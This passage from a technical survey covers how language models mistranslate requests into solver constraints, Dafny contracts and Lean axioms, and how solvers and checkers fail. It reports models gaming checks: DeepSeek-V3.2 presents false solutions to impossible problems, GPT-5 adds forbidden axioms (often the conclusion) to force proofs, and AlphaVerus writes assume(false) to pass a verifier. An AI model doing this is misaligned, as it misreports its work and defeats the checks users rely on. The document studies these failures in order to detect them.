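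Sarkar's experiment shows the danger of pressing a model to try again. Fourteen of the 77 problems were impossible. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told only that the solver had found nothing, it eventually presented false solutions to 11 of them. One problem was to colour four regions with three colours so that no neighbours matched, although each region bordered all the others. The model weakened the rule about neighbours and gave two regions the same colour.

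When given a list of the conflicting constraints, the model invented a solution to only one of the 14. The list may not fully explain the improvement, because that prompt also told the model to leave the program unchanged if the problem was truly impossible. Gemma 4 31B invented no solutions with either prompt.

### Reading the conflicting constraints

For the misread trip, the unsat core consists of `madrid`, `dublin` and `days`. Together, these constraints require at least three days in Madrid, at least three in Dublin, and a total of five days across the two stays. The user can ignore the prices and the museum and will probably object to the five-day total.

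If a request is feasible, its faithful constraints can all be true together, so any conflicting set must contain at least one unfaithful constraint. A user who reads the whole core will therefore either find a misreading or, if every line is faithful, know that the request is impossible. This works only if every assertion is labeled, including those from a database, because a missing flight can also make a trip look impossible.

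Z3's core may include constraints that aren't needed for the conflict. Sarkar removes these by deleting each constraint in turn and restoring it only if the conflict disappears without it. For the trip, this takes six solver calls and leaves the three constraints above. This set is minimal, meaning that removing any one constraint ends the conflict, but a different conflicting set might be smaller. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) notes that shorter explanations are easier to understand but that finding the shortest takes a lot of computation.

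The core also has to make sense to someone who didn't write the formulas. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) recommends using only variables and constraints that the user knows. *ORSMT* (2026), a system for checking optimisation programs, links constraints to the source text. With such a link, the user would see m + d = 5 next to the words "five days".

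Even a minimal core can require some thought. In one of Sarkar's rosters, the core had seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and a limit on each of six workers. The model had made the staffing requirement stricter than the text specified, and found a valid roster after relaxing it.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used similar deletions on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The program had eight stages, which should have represented the starting position and seven crossings. But it required eight crossings, which would return the boat to the shore it started from. Removing the rule that the boat changes shores each time made the problem solvable, although the rule was correct and the error was in applying it one time too many.

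In the bus-driver example, the program required a driver for task 24, although the data listed tasks only up to 23. A language model that reviewed the program identified a valid marker value as the error, and its repair left the problem unsolvable. The deletion test instead identified the requirement to cover every task and reported the range of task numbers in the data, which led to a correct repair.

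Dropped constraints were the largest group in the audit by Wang and colleagues, and Vaccarino and colleagues call them the main blind spot of their method. A dropped constraint usually leaves no conflict to analyse, so the solver returns a solution, and someone has to compare it with the original request to notice what is missing.

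## Specifications that pass the verifier but say the wrong thing

Programmers who prove their code correct can also drop a requirement without noticing. A program verifier checks the code only against a formal specification, so if the specification leaves out a requirement, the proof still succeeds.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A method (procedure) can have a contract, in which `requires` clauses (preconditions) state what must hold for the inputs and `ensures` clauses (postconditions) state what must then hold for the outputs. To prove a statement, the verifier passes the statement's negation to an SMT solver, Z3 by default, which looks for a counterexample (Dafny project, 2023).

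### A sorting program that returns nothing

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe a contract for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` clause means that no element of `b` is larger than a later one. The solver can refute this only by finding two positions in `b` whose elements are in the wrong order. The program returns an empty list for every input, including 3, 1, 2. An empty list has no positions, so the solver returns "unsat" and the program verifies.

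The missing requirement is that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Adding `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)` states this, so returning an empty list for a non-empty input now violates the specification. This clause isn't enough alone either, because a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it.

### Contracts that accept several answers

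Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, test whether a contract determines the output. For an input x and a postcondition Q, the accepted outputs are

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}.

A contract is strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted input, and weak if it has more than one for some input. For the input [3, 1, 2], the contract above accepts the empty list, [7], the correct answer and infinitely many other lists.

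To show that a contract is weak, the software makes small changes to the program and looks for a version that still verifies but gives a different output. To show that a contract is strong, it calls the method twice with the same input and has Dafny prove that the outputs are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's contract, so this proof can succeed only if the contract determines the output.

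One method calculated how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its contract required only that the result not be negative. A program that always returned 0 also passed the verifier, even though the original program returned 462 for one input.

Of 3,910 methods that Dafny had verified, 3,323 (85%) had weak contracts. That figure is poor evidence about ordinary code, because most of the methods came from a benchmark for which a language model had deliberately written some weak contracts. In the other benchmark, 51 of 218 contracts (23%) were weak, and human annotators had labelled 19 of those 51 as strong.

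A weak contract isn't always a mistake. If a method has to find an item in a list and the item occurs twice, either position is a good answer. But a missing requirement can matter a great deal. Silva and colleagues recount a study of IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny, whose specification didn't require the system to execute each request exactly once. When the researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, the faulty version still verified.

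Some "verified" programs have no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a system in which a language model writes Dafny code that a compiler then converts to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for the HumanEval coding benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition (`ensures` clause). The example in the prompt didn't have one either, so the model was following the pattern. Dafny still checked properties such as termination, but not whether the programs did their tasks.

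Their own system rejects any program without a postcondition that refers to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

### Kinds of formalization error

Kim and colleagues drew up a list of errors for logic problems, based partly on earlier studies of mistakes by students and language models:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
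| Mistranslation | "P and Q" for "if P then Q"; "some" for "all"; a reversed implication; "loves" for "likes" |
| Fabrication | An axiom with no basis in the text; the conclusion itself as an axiom |
| Omission | A missing premise; "everything is Q" for "everything that is P is Q" |
| Contradiction | Axioms that include both P and "not P" |

The sorting contract is a case of omission. A missing postcondition lets more programs pass, while an extra precondition limits the guarantee to fewer inputs. One faulty contract in the *claimcheck* benchmark, for swapping two integers, has an added precondition that the first integer is zero. A program can satisfy this contract and do anything when the first integer is not zero.

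Mistranslation can also weaken a contract. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests specifications for Rust programs, GPT-5.3-Codex had to require that the numbers in each pair have no common factor greater than 1. It required only that they not both be even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6.

### Putting the contract back into English

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, looks for such errors with two language models. The first is given only the contract and translates it into plain English. The second, the judge, compares this translation with the requirement and is not given the contract. Amster and colleagues argue that showing one model both the requirement and the contract would bias its answer, because a model that has just processed "sort a list" is likely to interpret the contract as describing sorting.

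In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array a and return the rest as c. The contract contains this line:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

A range in Dafny excludes its upper end, so the specification the translating model wrote requires c to contain every element except the last. The judge noticed that the original requirement was about the first element.

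The benchmark has 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal text. In 362 of them, the formal text is a Dafny contract. The rest are competition problems in mathematics, stated in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The Dafny pairs come from 62 textbook programs. Researchers altered the requirement in 62 pairs, the contract in 60, and both the contract and the program in another 60. All 182 defective pairs still verify in Dafny.

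Another 118 Dafny pairs contain harmless rewrites that Dafny proved equivalent to the originals, such as two `ensures` clauses merged into one with "and". Harmless rewrites make up about a third of the whole benchmark. Without them, a judge could score well just by noticing which texts someone had edited.

The score is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the percentage of defective pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepted every pair would score 50. In one of the two baselines, a single model received both texts and answered yes or no. In the other, the same model also received claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and common errors.

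| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single model with list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck gained 8.2 to 9.8 points over the single model and 4.2 to 6.0 over the single model with the list. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On Dafny, claimcheck rejected 94.5% of the defective pairs, compared with 92.3% for the single model with the list, so about ten of the 182 still passed. On Lean, the share of defective pairs it rejected fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong approvals would be better off there with the single model, despite its lower score.

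Hiding the requirement from the translating model seems to help the judge catch defective pairs. When Amster and colleagues let that model see the requirement, the judge rejected 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of them, as the researchers had predicted.

The judge in these tests was Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of the four judges tried, a single call with the list scored between 92.2 and 95.6, and claimcheck scored within a point of that in all four languages. But this comparison used the weaker version of claimcheck, in which the judge also sees the formal text. There are no results for Gemini when it sees only the English, so that version could still help. The weakest judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained up to 27.5 points over a single call without the list.

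All the defects in this benchmark were planted, and many were easy to find. In Isabelle, 92% of the defective pairs stated the opposite of the original theorem. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, called Mathesis, on Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled. There, translating back into English did worse than showing a judge both texts, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. So it is uncertain how much the two-step method helps with errors that models make on their own.

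### From logic to English and back to logic

A language model still makes the final decision in claimcheck. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, give that decision to a solver by adding another translation:

1. A model translates a rule into a formula φ₁.
2. It translates φ₁ back into English, without access to the original rule.
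3. It translates this English text into a second formula, φ₂.
4. Z3 checks whether φ₁ and φ₂ are equivalent, as in VERGE.

If the formulas differ, the system uses a model to diagnose, from all four texts, which translation went wrong first. It then redoes that translation and the ones after it, up to three times.

They tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. These are the percentages of rules for which the two formulas were equivalent:

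| Rules | Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 78.9 |

GPT-5.2 usually blamed the first translation. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 everything else, the rates after repair rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

The increase after repair may overstate how much the formalizations improved, because a user would keep φ₁, and repairing the third translation changes only φ₂. For the traffic rules, Claude blamed the third translation in 55% of its diagnoses and the first in 25%.

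The two formulas can also agree because they share an error. Suppose a rule forbids driving faster than 30 mph in a park except in an emergency, and the first translation, φ₁, drops the exception. The English version of φ₁ is then "nobody may drive faster than 30 mph in a park". An accurate translation of that sentence gives the same formula, and Z3 confirms that the two are equivalent.

After the model writes φ₁, the system uses the original rule again only if the formulas differ. If the second and third translations were always perfect, the formulas would always agree, however wrong φ₁ was. Amazon's three translations all start from the original text, so by default a missing exception goes undetected only if all three omit it.

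Agreement between the formulas is still some evidence that the translation is correct, perhaps because a rule that is hard to translate tends to cause errors at several steps. Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate language model compare each original rule with its English back-translation. It labeled the two unrelated or contradictory 1.45 to 2.52 times as often when the formulas differed as when they agreed. Across all their repair methods, it also flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed, although this model is unreliable on legal text.

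One of the researchers, who didn't know Z3's verdicts, also judged 25 of Claude's formalizations. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. The sample is small, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms caused by the later translations.

### Whether models bend a formalization to get a proof

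The errors so far could all be accidental. A model that has to produce a proof might also choose a formalization because it makes the proof possible. Kim and colleagues looked for this behaviour, which they call formalization gaming, in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used Lean, which checks finished proofs instead of searching for counterexamples. Like an SMT solver, Lean can't check whether axioms match an English text.

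The test used 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a similar benchmark. In the single-pass runs, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. Some prompts left the answer open. Others gave the model an answer to prove, so each problem ran twice, once for "true" and once for "false". A third set added the hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

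Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in these runs. When the prompt specified the wrong answer, the models mostly reported that they couldn't prove it. Another language model classified the formalization as faithful in 95 of the 124 proofs that had led to wrong answers. A valid proof from faithful axioms shouldn't give a wrong answer, so many of the 95 probably involve mislabelled or ambiguous problems, or errors that the classifying model missed. Specifying the wrong answer in the prompt did have some effect, as 17 of 49 wrong answers then came from unfaithful formalizations, compared with 12 of 75 without it.

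The results changed when the work had two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and then had to prove the theorem without changing anything. GPT-5 broke this rule and added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Two of these involved defective problems. The other 105 cases were:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
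| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that contradicts the others | 12 |
| Other changes, including two harmless ones | 4 |

GPT-5 tended to do this after a proof attempt failed. The set-up didn't allow it to return to the first stage, so if the axioms were too weak, it could either give up or add to them.

DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms in the second stage. Its errors were in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises. The FOLIO problem that needs an unstated rule linking a place to an event held there has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last Summer Olympics. GPT-5 kept the two separate, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the Olympics, even though it had written in its reasoning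 that this would make the theorem trivial. The proof succeeded, and the answer, "true", was correct.

A program can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. *DafnyCert* runs this kind of check on its own certificates and rejects any change outside the sections reserved for the proof. This comparison can't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because the axioms were wrong from the start and never changed.

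This also limits how reassuring the result for single-pass runs is. The researchers looked mainly at wrong answers and at problems for which a model had proved both "true" and "false". A mistranslation that leads to the right answer appears in neither group. They also examined a sample of correct answers, but relied on the classifying model to do so, and it had missed subtle errors in six of 50 cases they checked by hand.

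Evidence from Dafny also suggests that bad specifications are more often mistakes than tricks to get past the verifier. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of language models trained to write Dafny specifications. The specification was too weak in 60 cases, couldn't be verified in 51, and was trivial in only four.

### Cheap tests and what they miss

A program can detect some specification errors without reading the requirement, and contradictory assumptions are the clearest case. Dafny's developers give the example of a method `Find` that is specified to return a position strictly between `start` and `end`. If another method calls it with 0 and 1, the result would have to be a whole number strictly between 0 and 1, which doesn't exist. Dafny still assumes that the call returns such a number, and can then prove anything about it, including false statements.

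One test for contradictory assumptions is to add `assert false` after them. If the verifier proves it, the assumptions contradict each other. If the proof fails, they may be consistent, or the contradiction may be too hard for the solver to find. Dafny has an option that inspects the unsat core and warns when a proof didn't need the statement it was supposed to prove. This warning can fail to appear because the core may contain unnecessary parts. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a similar test for blockchain programs.

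In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) apply the idea to finished Lean proofs. They replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and run the proof again. If it still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. In one case, a reference work lists the zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the formalization ordered them by their real parts. No list of all the zeros can have that order, so the result was vacuous. A translation back into English had passed as faithful, and every model judge had accepted the theorem. The placeholder test still misses contradictions that the proof doesn't use.

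Another test is to try to prove the negation. *FaithformBench* (2026) gives a proving model both the formal statement and its negation, and records whether the statement is proved, refuted or neither. If the original informal statement is known to be true, a refutation shows that the formalization is wrong. The test misses statements that are true but too weak, and it misses contradictory assumptions, because they make the statement true and its negation impossible to prove. If the model finds neither proof, the test is inconclusive.

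A contract can also be tried on outputs that are known to be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues describe a benchmark, VeriContest, that turns postconditions into small programs for this purpose. For the sorting contract, the tests give these results:

| Test | Result | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prove `false` from the assumptions | No problem found | Weak contracts, and contradictions too hard for the solver |
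| Prove the negation | No problem found, since an empty list is in order | Statements that are true but too weak |
| Try a wrong output | Problem found: the contract accepts an empty list for 3, 1, 2 | Requirements that no example covers |
| Prove that only one output is possible | Problem found: many outputs are possible | Contracts that determine the wrong output |
| Translate into English and compare | Problem found if the judge notices that nothing requires the same numbers | Anything the translator or judge overlooks |

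The uniqueness test does not catch the error in the contract that removes the wrong end of an array. The contract counts as strong because it allows exactly one output for each input, but that output is wrong. To find the error, you need either the requirement or an example of a correct result.

Combining tests reduces wrong approvals but causes more false alarms. Mei and Douglas combined model judges with numerical and vacuity checks on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems. Of the formalizations the combination accepted, 9.2% were wrong, compared with 14.8% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. The combination also flagged 14.7% of correct formalizations, up from 8.0%.

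Their numerical check evaluates a formal statement at sample points, and it found an error that no comparison with the English text could have revealed. One problem in another dataset asserts that a single constant C limits a certain error for every function of a given type. For f(z) = eᶻ, one case of the claim is

|z| ≤ C|z|².

Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no constant satisfies as z approaches zero. All the model judges had accepted the formalization, which was a faithful translation of a false statement.

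## Errors and missing answers from the checkers themselves

Solvers sometimes return wrong verdicts, and more often they return none. A wrong verdict from a solver or validator makes even a faithful formalization useless. When a system checks a chatbot's claim by testing its negation, a false "unsat" leads it to approve a claim that doesn't follow, and a false "sat" leads it to withhold one that does. When a system plans a trip, a false "unsat" leads it to rule out a feasible trip.

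### Testing solvers with formulas whose answer is known

To catch a wrong verdict, testers need formulas whose correct verdict they already know. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, make them by merging two formulas that are both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable. Take two satisfiable ones:

φ₁ = x > 0 ∧ x > 1

φ₂ = y < 0 ∧ y < 1

The testing program introduces a new variable z to stand for x + y. Then x = z − y and y = z − x, so the program can replace some occurrences of x and y with these differences:

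x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1 ∧ z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1

If the two original formulas are satisfiable, the merged formula must be too. Any values that satisfy the originals, such as x = 2 and y = −1, still work as long as z is their sum, here 1. A solver that returns "unsat" therefore has a bug. If both originals are unsatisfiable, the program joins them with "or" and also asserts z = x + y. Without that assertion, the solver could satisfy the merged formula by picking a z that isn't the sum.

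Four months of this testing led to 57 bug reports for Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. Developers confirmed 45 and fixed 41. Of the confirmed bugs, 29 were soundness bugs (24 in Z3 and five in CVC4), in which the solver returns "sat" for an unsatisfiable formula or "unsat" for a satisfiable one.

Later testers mostly compared solvers with each other. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) swaps one operator in a formula for another of the same type and checks whether solvers disagree on the result. One of the Z3 bugs it found came from a missing axiom about converting integers to strings. *Once4All* (2025) inserts newly generated parts into old formulas. When one solver returns "sat" and another "unsat", it substitutes the first solver's values into the formula to find out which solver is wrong. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers*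 (Winterer, 2024) gives the totals for five years of such work, and *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reports a newer six-month campaign.

| Campaign, both solvers together | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed | Soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winterer and colleagues, 2020 | 57 | 45 | 41 | 29 |
| Winterer, 2019–2024 | 1,825 | – | 1,333 | 483, of which 349 fixed |
| *Once4All*, 2025 | 45 | 43 | 40 | 4 |
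| Maltsis and Winterer, 2026 | 40 | 37 | 26 | not counted separately |

The five-year total includes the 2020 campaign. Of its 483 soundness bugs, 395 were in Z3 and 88 in CVC4 or cvc5, and 286 of the 483 occurred under default settings. Most reports are now of crashes, which made up 35 of the 45 bugs from *Once4All*. Most of those 45 bugs affected only development versions, though three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

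A false "sat" is easy to expose by substituting the solver's values into the formula. In one case from 2026, Z3 returned "sat" for a formula that required two whole numbers a and b with a × b = 12 × 0.57936 = 6.95232. No such numbers exist, because the product of two whole numbers is always whole, and the values Z3 returned didn't satisfy the formula.

When a solver wrongly returns "unsat", it gives the user no values to check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, asked Z3 for a set B that contains only numbers from 0 to 3, includes 0, and has four elements when joined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} qualifies, but Z3 returned "unsat" under default settings in every version Philipp tried. Philipp reported three Z3 bugs on 18 November 2026, and the maintainers closed all three reports within three days, two of them with a fix.

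### Proofs that a small program can check

A solver can back up "unsat" with a proof, also called a certificate. For the six-hour delay in the refund example, a proof could look like this:

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d = 6 | Assertion |
| 2 | d < 5, or r | Assertion (the rule) |
| 3 | not r | Assertion (the negated claim) |
| 4 | d ≠ 6, or d ≥ 5 | Arithmetic |
| 5 | Contradiction | Lines 1, 4, 2 and 3 |

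To check line 4, a program assumes the opposite, d = 6 and d < 5. This gives d ≥ 6 and −d > −5, which add up to 0 > 1, which is false. For line 5, lines 1 and 4 give d ≥ 5, line 2 then gives r, and line 3 contradicts r. Each line lists what it relies on, so the checking program doesn't have to search and can be far smaller than a solver.

cvc5 can write proofs in several formats. According to cvc5's *Proof format* page on LFSC, that format has basic support for every theory in the solver, but some of its proofs contain "trust steps", which state a formula without justifying it. For cvc5's own format, a checker called Ethos returns "correct" if the proof justifies every step and "incomplete" if it contains a trust step, as cvc5's *Proof format* page on that calculus explains. An automated system should treat "incomplete" as an unproved verdict. A third format, Alethe, works with outside checkers,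 including Isabelle.

Z3's proofs have been less dependable. *Proofs for SMT* lists flaws in the solver's older proof format, including incomplete arithmetic steps and files that Z3 can't read back. *Topics in SMT* outlines a newer design in which theory-specific rules justify steps about equality and arithmetic, and axioms justify many of the others. A proof in this style can also assume such facts without proof, which leaves a gap like cvc5's trust steps.

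Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 so that it writes a certificate with each "unsat". The certificates cover equality, integer and real arithmetic, user-defined data types and statements about "every x". Bit-vectors (machine numbers) and floating-point numbers go through a separate procedure, while queries with strings or arrays get no certificate. Philipp tested 3,726 queries from Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and all of them passed. Checking took about as long as Verus had taken to verify the programs. But the agents designed the format around queries like these, so coverage of other kinds will probably be lower. A failed check leaves the verdict unconfirmed but doesn't show that it is wrong.

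Producing proofs also slows the solver down. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) reduces this slowdown for cvc5 with a lighter format, but offers checkers for only two theories.

Philipp found bugs in three proof checkers that make them accept false proofs. One, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. Given that x₈ is true and x₁₀ is false, it takes a line containing −010 to mean that x₈ is false and wrongly reports a contradiction. Philipp's own checkers come with machine-checked proofs of correctness, but at first those proofs didn't cover the final message the checkers print. A version with two exit commands swapped still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected.

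A solver can also produce a valid proof for the wrong problem. Philipp discovered that the solver introduced in *Sundance* (2026) ignores the commands for withdrawing assertions. Many scripts use these commands to test a claim and its negation in turn against the same premises. Sundance would merge the two tests into one problem containing both the claim and its negation, then return "unsat" with a valid proof. A checker can detect this error only if it reads the original script and compares it with the proof's assumptions.

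### Why a solver may have no answer

Some questions are too hard for any solver to answer in every case. Nonlinear integer arithmetic, in which unknown whole numbers multiply each other, is the standard example. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Even short equations can be hard:

x³ + y³ + z³ = 42

The first known solution to this equation dates from 2019, and its numbers have 17 digits. A solver that ran out of time on it in 2018 would have been wrong to report that no solution exists. The Madrid trip doesn't have this problem because its room rates are fixed numbers. If both the number of nights and the nightly rate were unknown, the cost would be a product of two unknowns.

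Statements about "every x" cause a different difficulty. Suppose a rule says that every passenger delayed by at least five hours is due a refund. The solver uses the rule by applying it to particular passengers. If Ana was delayed six hours, applying it to her is enough to prove that she is due a refund. If a claim doesn't follow from the rules, no choice of passenger leads to a contradiction, and the solver has to show that the rules can hold for everyone at once. It can often do this for simple rules, but a rule such as "every booking has a later booking" produces a new booking each time the solver applies it, so the search may never end. Amazon's policy models avoid this problem by excluding such statements.

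Solvers sometimes fail to answer for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. Winterer counts 31 incompleteness bugs, in which a solver fails on formulas it should be able to decide, and developers had fixed 20 of them. Philipp notes that changes that don't affect a query's meaning can still change the solver's response. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) studies this problem in Z3 and cvc5. *ELFuzz* (2025) found that a missing parenthesis in one command sent cvc5 into an endless loop. A language model could easily make that mistake, so the software that runs the solver needs to enforce its own time limit.

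A solver may return "unknown" when a system tests the claim that a refund is due, meaning that it has neither found a counterexample nor ruled one out. Software that treats this as "no objection" may promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow, while treating it as "false" may deny one that is due. If the solver returns "unknown" when the system checks the premises alone, they may still contradict each other, which would make a later "unsat" vacuous. More time, a second solver or a simpler formula may produce a verdict.

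### When symbols don't mean what the author expects

A solver can also give a correct answer that surprises the person who wrote the formulas. In SMT-LIB, every division has a value, but the standard doesn't fix that value when the divisor is zero, so the solver may assign any value. The formulas 1/0 = 5 and 1/0 = 6 are therefore each satisfiable, but not together, because 1/0 must have the same value throughout any one solution.

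This can make an impossible request look possible. Suppose a hotel stay costs $500 in total, may last at most three nights, and may cost at most $100 a night:

```
(declare-const nights Int)
(assert (<= 0 nights 3))
(assert (<= (/ 500.0 (to_real nights)) 100.0))
(check-sat)              ; verdict: sat, with nights = 0
```

One, two or three nights would all be too expensive. With zero nights, the solver can give 500/0 any value, such as 7, and so meet the limit. Adding `(assert (> nights 0))` correctly makes the formulas unsatisfiable. When the system is testing a claim, the solver's freedom to choose the result of dividing by zero can also produce a false counterexample and cause the system to withhold a correct answer.

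SMT-LIB's integers also differ from those in most programs because they have no upper limit, so x + 1 > x is always true. In a signed 32-bit machine number, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 typically gives −2,147,483,648. A proof about unbounded integers therefore doesn't cover a program that uses 32-bit numbers, unless its values stay within range. Modeling the overflow requires bit-vectors. Integer division can also differ for negative numbers, since −7 divided by 2 gives −4 in SMT-LIB but −3 in C.

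Even solver developers misread the standard. A `let` expression in SMT-LIB gives names to several values at the same time, so the second value can't refer to the first new name. Philipp found that two solvers, Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1, allowed it to, and returned "unsat" for a satisfiable formula. (Bitwuzla 0.10.0 fixes this.)

### Defects in VAL and a validator with a proof

According to King's College London, VAL treats actions as simultaneous if their times differ by less than its tolerance for rounding. In a plan that measures time in hours, the default tolerance of 0.01 is 36 seconds. If a robot opens a door 20 seconds before driving through it, VAL treats the two actions as simultaneous and may reject the plan because the door isn't open yet. To avoid this, the user has to set a tolerance smaller than the gaps between actions.

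VAL also has bugs that don't involve time. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL could confuse two different facts. If an action required `(P OA OB)`, VAL accepted `(P O AOB)` instead. Both pairs of names spell OAOB without the space. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also rejected some valid plans containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 problems from planning competitions.

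One alternative to VAL is a validator proved in Isabelle to accept a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. People still have to read and agree with the definition of a valid plan, which takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines for the corresponding code in VAL. The proof doesn't cover the parser that reads the PDDL files or the code that prints the result, and users must also trust Isabelle. The program is about as fast as VAL and handles most competition problems, but not actions with durations. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* later added support for these.

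### How the risks compare

The available error rates for solvers and formalizations come from different settings, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| Source of error | What was measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Test formulas that triggered any bug in *Once4All* | 727 of about 10 million (0.007%) |
| Solver | Z3's "unsat" verdicts that failed Philipp's check | 0 of 3,726 |
| Formalization or benchmark label | Wrong answers among those Amazon's checks approved | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
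| Formalization | GPT-5.5's accepted Planetarium files that weren't equivalent to the reference | 4 of 59 (6.8%) |

The first figure comes from formulas meant to expose bugs, and it includes crashes. If the queries behind the second figure were an independent random sample, the true error rate would probably be below 0.1%. The formalization figures are more than fifty times as high. When time is limited, it therefore makes sense to check the formalization before the solver, at least for ordinary arithmetic and rules. Newer or less common theories, such as Z3's finite sets, are riskier.

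These rates describe accidental errors. They could be misleading for a model that is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its work, because training would then favour any trick that gets work accepted. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a system whose model learned to get programs past Verus by writing `assume(false)`, which makes every later claim provable. A filter can look for that command. A false "unsat" from a solver bug leaves nothing suspicious in the program's text, though a certificate check could still catch it.
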